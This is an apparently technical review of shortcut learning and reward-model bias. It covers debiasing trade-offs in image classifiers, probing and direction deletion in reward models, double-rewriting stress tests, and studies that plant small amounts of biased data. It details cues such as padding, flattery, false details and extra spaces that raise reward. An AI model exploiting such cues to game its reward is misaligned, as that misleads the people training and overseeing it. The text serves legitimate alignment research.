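In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts, to test what happens to one shortcut when a developer mitigates the other. Each image shows a car on a background, with a second object beside it. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the 8,000 training images, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A typical urban car appears in an alley next to a fire hydrant, and a typical country car on a forest road next to a cow. Neither cue matches the car in only 0.25% of the images.

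Several debiasing methods require labels for the cue. Group DRO, for example, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Li and colleagues gave such methods labels for one cue or both. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on images with misleading cues and overall accuracy.

| Method | Cue labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
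|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| DFR | Both | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Whenever a method had labels for only one cue, it reduced errors from that cue but increased errors from the other. In the worst case, training on a balanced subset with object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

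Methods that infer the cue themselves had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, looks for a shortcut in a briefly trained network. After one pass through the data, such a network relies mostly on the background, and EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. After two passes, the network relies more on the object, and the results reversed, with a background gap of 21.5 points and an object gap of 6.8.

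Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut one network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training to reduce reliance on texture narrowed the texture gap from 69.4 points to 64.0, but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. Many of the other increases on ImageNet were also small, and the evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

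The paper's own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires the developer to know what the shortcuts are but not to label them in each image. The developer makes one altered version of the training data per shortcut, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate last layer on each version. Another classifier predicts which kind of alteration an image resembles, and its predictions determine how much weight each last layer gets. On UrbanCars, the three gaps fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with overall accuracy of 96.7% compared with 97.6% for standard training. On ImageNet, every gap was smaller than with standard training, but the texture gap was still 61 points. These tests cover only the shortcuts the developer had listed, so they don't show what happens to others.

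### Why treating one cue exposes another

Alavi explains these results without assuming that the network switches to the second cue. In an idealized linear model, each cue adds to the correct class's score when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it conflicts with the label. Randomizing one cue during training brings its weight to zero and, with the standard logistic loss, leaves the other cues' weights unchanged.

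Suppose the car itself contributes 2 points, and the background and the object contribute 3 points each. The classifier is right whenever the total is above zero.

| Image | Before | After removing the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background misleads | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Object misleads | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

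The classifier relies on the object exactly as much as before, but it now fails when the object is misleading because the background no longer compensates. The lowest total, however, has risen from −4 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, treating more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

The UrbanCars results fit this account. In all eight experiments with labels for a single cue, accuracy on images where both cues were misleading rose from about 29% to between 31% and 70%. The results don't rule out that some networks also came to rely more on the untreated cue. To test this, a verifier would have to change only that cue in the images and compare the effect on each network before and after debiasing.

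Alavi replicated the pattern on bird photographs with two cues, a background and a watermark. Randomizing the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The theory was less exact for the networks trained on cats and dogs. It predicted no change for images whose misleading cues had all been treated, but accuracy on them fell by 8.5 points, probably because the animals were hard to recognize and the other cues had been correcting some of the network's mistakes.

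In a further experiment with eight cues, Alavi randomized four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only non-randomized cues were misleading, so learning to ignore some cues did not lead the network to ignore the rest.

The experiment with eight cues also showed that a common test, counting changed predictions, can miss shortcuts. Changing one cue rarely changed the network's prediction because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the underlying score found all eight. Kim and colleagues' flip test, which counts how often a length change reverses a reward model's choice, could miss a cue in the same way. Since a reward model outputs a score, the verifier can record how much the reward changes even when the ranking doesn't.

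Training on altered examples can harm a model if the alterations change what the label depends on. When 5% of Alavi's background edits also swapped in the wrong bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A developer who uses a language model to shorten or pad responses faces the same risk if some rewrites also change the responses' quality.

Debiasing can increase reliance on the cue it is meant to suppress. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found this with several penalties on a model's weights. One of them, L1, grows with the total size of the weights. If a shortcut carries the same information as two legitimate features together, using the shortcut alone can require less total weight, so the penalty pushes the model toward the shortcut. In other settings, such penalties reduced reliance on the shortcut.

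### Where the comparison with reward models is weak

A classifier only has to score the right class highest. In Alavi's linear model, the classifier gets every group right once the relevant feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so the developer can leave some shortcuts untreated. For example, if the car (the relevant feature) contributed 4 points and the object (a shortcut) contributed 3, the object could never change the answer.

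In a reward model, a spurious cue still matters when quality outweighs it. If quality is worth 4 points and a confident tone 3, a good response always scores higher than a bad one, but of two equally good responses, the confident one scores higher. A debiased reward model could therefore pass the equivalent of a worst-group test and still give a policy a strong incentive to sound confident.

UrbanCars also has a fixed proportion of images in which both cues mislead, whereas a policy can make a rare combination common. None of these image experiments included a search for high scores, so a small gap for a second cue is weak evidence of how far a policy would exploit it.

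The planted cues were also more clearly spurious than the ones in reward models. A fire hydrant has no bearing on whether a car is a sedan, whereas the length of a response can be relevant to its quality.

Reward models are usually much larger than the networks in these experiments, but size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Several found that larger models were more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they are better at picking up any pattern in the examples, including a spurious one.

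## Probing a debiased reward model

A probe can show whether a debiased reward model still encodes a cue. To show whether the reward depends on the cue, a verifier also has to alter or delete what the probe found and measure how the reward changes. Either step can mislead if set up carelessly.

### Building the probe

The last hidden state is the natural place to start, because it is the reward head's only input. If the developer edited an earlier layer, the verifier should probe that layer and every later one, since later layers can rebuild what an edit removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the edit was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was in one of the last layers. The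 pattern reversed when the word itself was masked, so it is hard to predict where a cue will reappear.

If the developer edited only the last hidden state, probing early layers is less useful, because the edit leaves them unchanged.

The probe's training examples should be pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ only in the cue, but such pairs are hard to construct. For hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers starting with "The answer is" with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedged answers are seven words longer, so a probe could learn to detect length instead of hedging. Adding seven words of neutral filler to the direct answers would prevent this. Their length pairs have a similar weakness, because the instruction for padding the math solutions was to add more explanation and context, which may have made some solutions clearer.

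All responses to one prompt should go into the same data split. Otherwise, a probe can get a test response right because it resembles a training response to the same prompt. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used 40% of their sentences to build edits, another 40% to train the probes that checked the edits, and the remaining 20% for testing. They also balanced the checking probes' data so that the target property was independent of the most likely confound. For a reward model, this could mean making correct answers equally common among long and short responses.

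The probe used for checking must be new, because a model can learn to defeat one particular classifier, as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training. The check should use both a linear probe and a small neural network, since most erasure methods target only linear information. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits were the most reliable in BERT's first nine layers, while a linear edit was the most reliable in the last three. This suggests that linear probes are more likely to miss a cue in earlier layers.

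### Is the probe only memorizing?

A flexible probe can do well by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it can only do by memorizing each word's tag. They call the difference between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on random tags the probe's selectivity.

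| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

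Memorizing prompts doesn't help a probe that is tested on new ones, so a control for reward models should target features that many responses share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will pass a later test. Early states pass more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one language model and 0.263 in another. With a reward model, the verifier could shuffle the labels "long" and "short" among responses on the same subject or by the same language model.

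Accuracy also doesn't show how much data a probe needed, but compression, the measure that Mendelson and Belinkov used, does. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, calculate the number of bits behind it, called the description length, for a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, trains a probe on them, uses it to encode the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues. With K possible labels, the total is

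L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | their hidden states),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose two probes for a yes-or-no cue both end up 95% accurate on 1,000 examples, with matching confidence. If one gets there after 50 examples and the other after 800, and both guess until then, the labels take about 322 bits with the first and 857 with the second.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%. But the real tags had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. If a cue's description length rose after debiasing while probe accuracy stayed the same, that would mean the cue is still present but harder to extract.

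### Connecting the probe to the reward

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by deleting information about it and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its main task. Elazar and colleagues applied it to word prediction in BERT. A linear probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting part-of-speech information, which a probe could identify with 92.3% accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion.

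Two controls help show whether a drop in performance comes from losing the property itself. One is to delete the same number of random directions, which should do less harm. The other is to restore the property's true value and retrain the layers that follow, which should recover most of the performance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran both controls in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they deleted grammatical relations from BERT with INLP, which took 779 projections, word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations. Mean projection, which removes differences between averages, took 41 projections and reduced accuracy to 79.5%, while 41 random ones left it at 94.0%. Restoring the true labels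 brought accuracy back to 96.8%, compared with 87.1% after INLP. A few extreme examples can distort an average, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend running the controls every time.

For a debiased reward model, the verifier can train a new linear probe for length on the edited hidden states and delete the direction q that it finds. If the reward head is linear and q has length 1, the deletion lowers the reward by (w · q)(q · h), where w is the head's weight vector and h is the hidden state. Deleting a single random direction is a weak control because in 4,096 dimensions its cosine with w is typically about 1/64, so the reward changes almost not at all. A stricter control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and delete the direction it finds. If ranking accuracy falls after q is deleted, the verifier can train a new head on the remaining hidden state plus the word count. If accuracy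 doesn't recover, the deletion probably removed more than length, which is why Kumar and colleagues object to amnesic probing.

The verifier can also change a cue's value instead of deleting it, for example by shifting the hidden state of a short response toward those of long ones. Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT, targeting whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They used independent probes to score each edit from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully it changed the target property, and also scored how well it preserved another property. The two deletion methods scored about 0.3 on completeness and 0.78 on preservation. A linear method that switched singular to plural and vice versa scored 1.00 and 0.72. They suspect that deletion scores badly because the subject of every real sentence is either singular or plural, so deleting that property produces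 hidden states unlike any the probes were trained on. Deleting length could cause the same problem, since every real response has a length. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used both scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about the size of many current reward models.

### Five reward models before and after an edit

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on a smaller language model, DeBERTa. For each cue, they subtracted α(p · h)p from the last hidden state h, where p is the difference-of-averages direction for that cue. In all but one experiment, they set the strength α to 1, which deletes the direction. Before deleting several directions together, they made the directions perpendicular to one another.

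The test for length bias measured how often each model preferred a correct math solution to an incorrect one, using both the concise and the padded version of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
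| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

Padding helped the correct answer only with DeBERTa. That model's accuracy was at chance on the concise solutions and, without the length direction, no better on the padded ones. The four newer models penalized padding, which lowered accuracy most for AllenAI-Llama-8B, by 25 points. Removing the length direction reduced that loss to 6.4 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it reduced the loss only from 7.5 points to 5.5.

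The length edit also changed the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench. It fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose for all four newer models, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The correlation should rise when an edit removes a penalty on length, but a developer who looked only at the correlation would have rejected the edit.

Before the edit, hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, the drop was under 2 points for the newer models, and DeBERTa slightly favored hedging. The edit preserved some useful information. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one. After the edit, it did so 65.4% of the time on questions it could answer and 33.7% of the time on questions it could not.

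A related experiment shows that deleting too much can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the reward model's preference for higher confidence and its ability to answer the question. Deleting the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where an edit at half strength left it unchanged. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained with DIR, too strong a penalty reduced the measured bias but also greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench.

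The position edit worked on only some models. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice math questions and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. This spread fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and it stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

Average accuracy on RewardBench2 hardly changed. It was 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% after either the length or the position edit, 70.1% after the hedging edit and 69.3% after all of them together. Fein and colleagues conclude that no edit lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. This is a lenient margin, because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest losses from the length edit were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

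### Agreement with the user

Deleting a direction did much more harm when the cue was agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added to each question a line in which the user suggests an answer. On questions that the reward models could answer without the suggestion, they still preferred the user's wrong answer 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. The researchers then deleted the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing.

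This reduced agreement with wrong users in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also reduced agreement with correct users in 18 of the 20, measured on questions that the reward model got wrong on its own. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while agreement with correct users fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

The worst result was for AllenAI-Llama-8B on multiple-choice math questions. Agreement with correct users fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, a clear overcorrection, while agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, so the bias itself also got worse. If the edit had only made the model less inclined to agree, both figures would have fallen. The edit probably also removed information about which answers were correct, the kind of damage Kumar and colleagues predict when a probe mixes the cue with the main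 task.

### What the separability figures can support

Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if deleting a linear direction largely corrects it, and they put length, hedging and position in this group. To get independent evidence, they ran one round of INLP for each cue, with logistic regression as the classifier. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) before and after the deletion.

| Reward model | Length | Position | Hedging | Agreement with correct or wrong users | Style |
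|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
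| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

The agreement column measures whether a linear classifier can distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a wrong one, not whether the models encode agreement. In most of the models, the classifier could barely tell them apart, which helps explain why deleting a single agreement direction affected both kinds of agreement.

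Style refers to how typical a response is of a particular language model. Rewards correlated weakly with style in all five reward models, averaging about 0.1 in size and reaching 0.37 in one case. Fein and colleagues classify style as high-complexity, but in four of the five models a single deletion lowered its AUROC to about 0.54, much as it did for hedging. The results therefore support their classification less clearly for style than for the other cues.

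This experiment deleted a direction found by logistic regression, whereas the edits that changed the rewards used differences of averages. The table therefore doesn't show what remained in the edited reward models. Another linear probe on the same data would add little, because deleting the difference of averages already prevents linear probes from detecting the cue in the fitting data.

The separability figures also did not predict how much of the bias remained. Length was still fairly easy to detect in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after the deletion (AUROC 0.770), but the length edit removed three quarters of that model's accuracy loss from padding. In Skywork-Llama-8B the remaining AUROC was lower (0.587), but the edit removed only about a quarter of the loss. Position was almost undetectable in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after the deletion, yet the position edit hardly changed its bias. A low AUROC in one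 experiment therefore can't substitute for measuring the rewards. However, because the deletions differed, these comparisons don't prove that a reward model used a cue that probes could no longer find.

All the classifiers were linear and used only the final layer. A small neural network might still detect length in AllenAI-Llama-8B after the deletion that left a linear classifier at 0.509. That would show the model still encodes length, but not that its reward depends on length.

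### Reading the two results together

The verifier should first run both tests on the original reward model. If the probe can't detect the cue there, or changing the cue doesn't affect the reward, a null result after debiasing means little.

If a newly trained probe detects the cue and changing the cue changes the reward, the debiased model still uses the cue. Deleting the direction the probe found shows how much of the cue's effect on the reward depends on that direction.

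If the probe detects the cue but the reward doesn't change, the model encodes the cue without using it on the prompts tested. This is acceptable for a finished reward model, though a head retrained on the same hidden states could start using the cue. The verifier should check the change in reward for each pair as well as the average, because increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others.

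The probe may also find nothing even though adding the cue changes the reward. The reward is a linear function of the last hidden state, so if the cue consistently raises it, a linear probe with enough data should detect the cue. The probe may have had too few examples, or the effect may be small compared with other differences between responses. The effect may also change direction from prompt to prompt, which a linear probe can miss. Or the intervention may have changed something besides the cue, as padding can when it makes a solution clearer. Unless the verifier can show that the intervention did this, the change in reward should count for more than the failed probe, because the policy is optimized against the reward.

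If neither test finds anything, the model has probably stopped using the cue on prompts like those tested. The edit may still have removed useful information, so the verifier should also test cases where the cue deserves a reward, such as agreement with a user who is right.

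## Stress tests on fixed sets of responses

The most direct way to test whether a reward model uses a cue is to change the cue in a response and score both versions. Unlike a probe, this test needs no access to activations, and it detects the cue's effect on the score no matter how the model computes it. However, it is hard to change the cue without changing anything else.

### Rewriting a response twice

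It is easier to compare the average reward of responses that have the cue with the average of those that don't, but the two groups usually differ in other ways too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of negative reviews that also contain more typos. A comparison by sentiment would then measure the effect of typos as well. They want to estimate the average treatment effect,

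E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)],

where y₁ and y₀ are the same response to prompt x with and without the cue. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so a language model has to write the missing version.

The rewriter also makes other changes. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the verifier compares an original with its rewrite, they count the effect of the corrected spelling as part of the cue's effect. Reber and colleagues therefore have the rewriter restore the cue's original value in a second rewrite, and they compare the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling.

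They tested the method on a cue that should have almost no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that did, and scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. Two of the reviews received these rewards:

| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
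| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The effect is the reward with an initial vowel minus the reward without one, and these two reviews give three different estimates of it.

- Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
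- Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05.

The full experiment showed the same pattern. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the first two estimates moved further from zero, while the third stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with this method costs only about $60.

The proof that rewriting twice gives the right answer assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the cue is present. Length is likely to violate the first assumption. Suppose the rewriter lengthens a response by adding a useful example that raises the reward by half a point, and shortens it by deleting the example. Only the long version then has the example, so the estimated effect of length is half a point too high even after a second rewrite. The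 verifier therefore still has to read a sample of the pairs.

Adding a cue to responses that lack it can also have a substantially different effect than removing it from responses that have it. If the reference policy rarely shows the cue, the effect of adding it matters more, because the policy could add the cue to gain reward.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They found much larger effects of length with simple comparisons of averages than with rewriting twice, and they conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparisons. This is unlikely to be true of every reward model, given how much padding helped DeBERTa in the experiments by Fein and colleagues.

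### Five cues and what people prefer

People may also prefer the altered response, so a reward model that scores it higher is not necessarily wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore collected human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided which response counted as preferred. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three language models used as judges.

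The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, even though lists look like the worse bias from the preference rates alone. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

Similar overall rates can also be misleading. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs. A verifier therefore needs to compare the choices pair by pair.

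One of the study's examples shows how rewriting a response to change its length can also change its content. The short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version recommends at least 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging and mentions cortisol. It has more detail and jargon, so a preference for it would not be a preference for length alone.

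To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added the cue to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before fine-tuning, the models had preferred lists as often as people did and flattery somewhat less often, so training against these cues overcorrected. The average RewardBench score hardly changed, so the benchmark detected neither the improvements nor the overcorrection.

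### What the standard benchmarks can detect

RM-Bench is more informative about style than RewardBench because it reports separate accuracies for pairs in which the better response is the elaborate one and pairs in which the worse response is. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, length calibration made FsfairX penalize elaborate responses but left its overall accuracy unchanged, so reporting only the average would have hidden the penalty.

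The benchmarks also contain spurious cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the six parts of RewardBench 2 for surface features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, so this feature nearly identifies the preferred response. In the part that tests how reward models handle ties, length had an odds ratio of 2.0, even though that part was designed to be neutral. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, though the search may have missed features it could not express.

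A reward model can therefore gain points on the safety part by rewarding apologies, and could lose them if a developer removed that bias, so a small drop in the score after debiasing doesn't prove that debiasing harmed the model. A model with a high score can still rely on shortcuts. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, yet it penalized padding and hedging in correct answers.

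### Formatting, and how little data it takes to teach a bias

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a researcher can delete bold type or list markers without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected 200 responses for each of several patterns and removed the pattern from a copy of each response. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the pattern.

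| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal, but this may be too strict for lists, because people in the other study preferred them.

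OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several biases, including length but not formatting. Its preference for bold type fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, a difference too large to be chance with 200 pairs. A test of only the targeted cues would have missed this increase. Reber and colleagues tested the same two models and found that length bias fell by less than a comparison of averages suggested. The further training may also have made the model penalize complexity.

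In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much biased data it takes to create a preference for bold type or lists. They started with 71,600 response pairs that contained neither, then added pairs in which the preferred response had one of these formats and the other was the same response without it.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
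| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bold and list figures come from separate training runs. In a dataset of this size, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. These small numbers are probably enough because the two responses in each pair differ only in formatting, so the model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding the pattern. None of the other 71,600 pairs contain the pattern, so none counteract this effect. Ordinary data would usually include some counterexamples, which might weaken the effect of the same number of biased pairs.

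Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting every example with a pattern does not fully remove the bias, because the model trained without bold type still preferred bold responses 57.5% of the time. This evidence is weak, since with 200 pairs a model with no preference could reach about 57% by chance. A stronger reason to doubt a filter is that it has to be nearly perfect, since a developer who deletes most of the biased pairs but leaves a hundred could still end up with a biased reward model.

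### Planting a cue to check the debiasing

Deliberate contamination can also test a debiasing method. Researchers plant a cue in clean training data, apply the method and check whether the reward model learned the cue anyway. Unlike with natural cues, they know exactly what the cue is and how often it accompanied the better answer.

In their flattery test, Ng and colleagues set a target accuracy by training a comparison model on the same data without the planted phrase. Their debiased model stayed within 5 points of that target no matter how often the phrase appeared with the right answer in the test data, while a standard model was sometimes more than 15 points off. In their test with shoe reviews, a model that assigned random rewards had the lowest measured bias, so a bias score means little without an accuracy score.

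The tests of DIR, the method that trains a reward model against a small classifier, allow a stricter check than the comparison with a standard model. Li and colleagues added their flattering phrase mostly to chosen responses in some training runs and mostly to rejected responses in others. They used the same test set in both cases, with the phrase added to the rejected responses, so a reward model unaffected by the phrase would do equally well after either kind of training.

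| Training examples with the phrase | Standard, mostly in rejected | Standard, mostly in chosen | DIR, mostly in rejected | DIR, mostly in chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 92.2% | 86.2% |

DIR was more accurate than the standard model in every case, but its accuracy still depended on where the phrase had appeared. At the highest level of contamination, DIR reduced this difference in accuracy from 11.0 points to 6.0, but at 20% contamination the difference was 7.9 points for the standard model and 8.5 for DIR. Some of DIR's advantage therefore seems to come from better overall accuracy, and the debiased model still relied on the phrase.

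A planted phrase is an easy case because its wording never changes and it has no connection with quality. A method that fails to remove it will probably struggle with natural flattery too, but removing it is only weak evidence that the method works on flattery in general.

### Searching for cues nobody has named

All of these tests require someone to name the cue first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated that step in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and applied their method to Skywork-Llama-8B. Their search needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs.

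For each of 20 topics, a language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes attributes more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with it less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising attributes, a language model generates variations on them, and the process repeats.

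The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with three different rewriters, to reduce the risk that quirks of one rewriter explained the result. For ten of the 17, the reward model's preference and the judge's opposite preference were both statistically significant.

The strangest finding was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search reached in four steps on questions about politics:

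| Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search began with typography only because one sampled response contained a typo. The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so someone testing for sloppy text in general would have found nothing wrong.

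Another candidate, an uncited quotation from an official, led Wang and colleagues to suspect a broader and more serious bias. They tested for it by adding specific false details to answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time.

Some preferences depended on the topic. Of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model favored only bold type across a broad mix of prompts, but on how-to questions it also strongly favored lists. An audit set with few how-to questions could miss the preference for lists.

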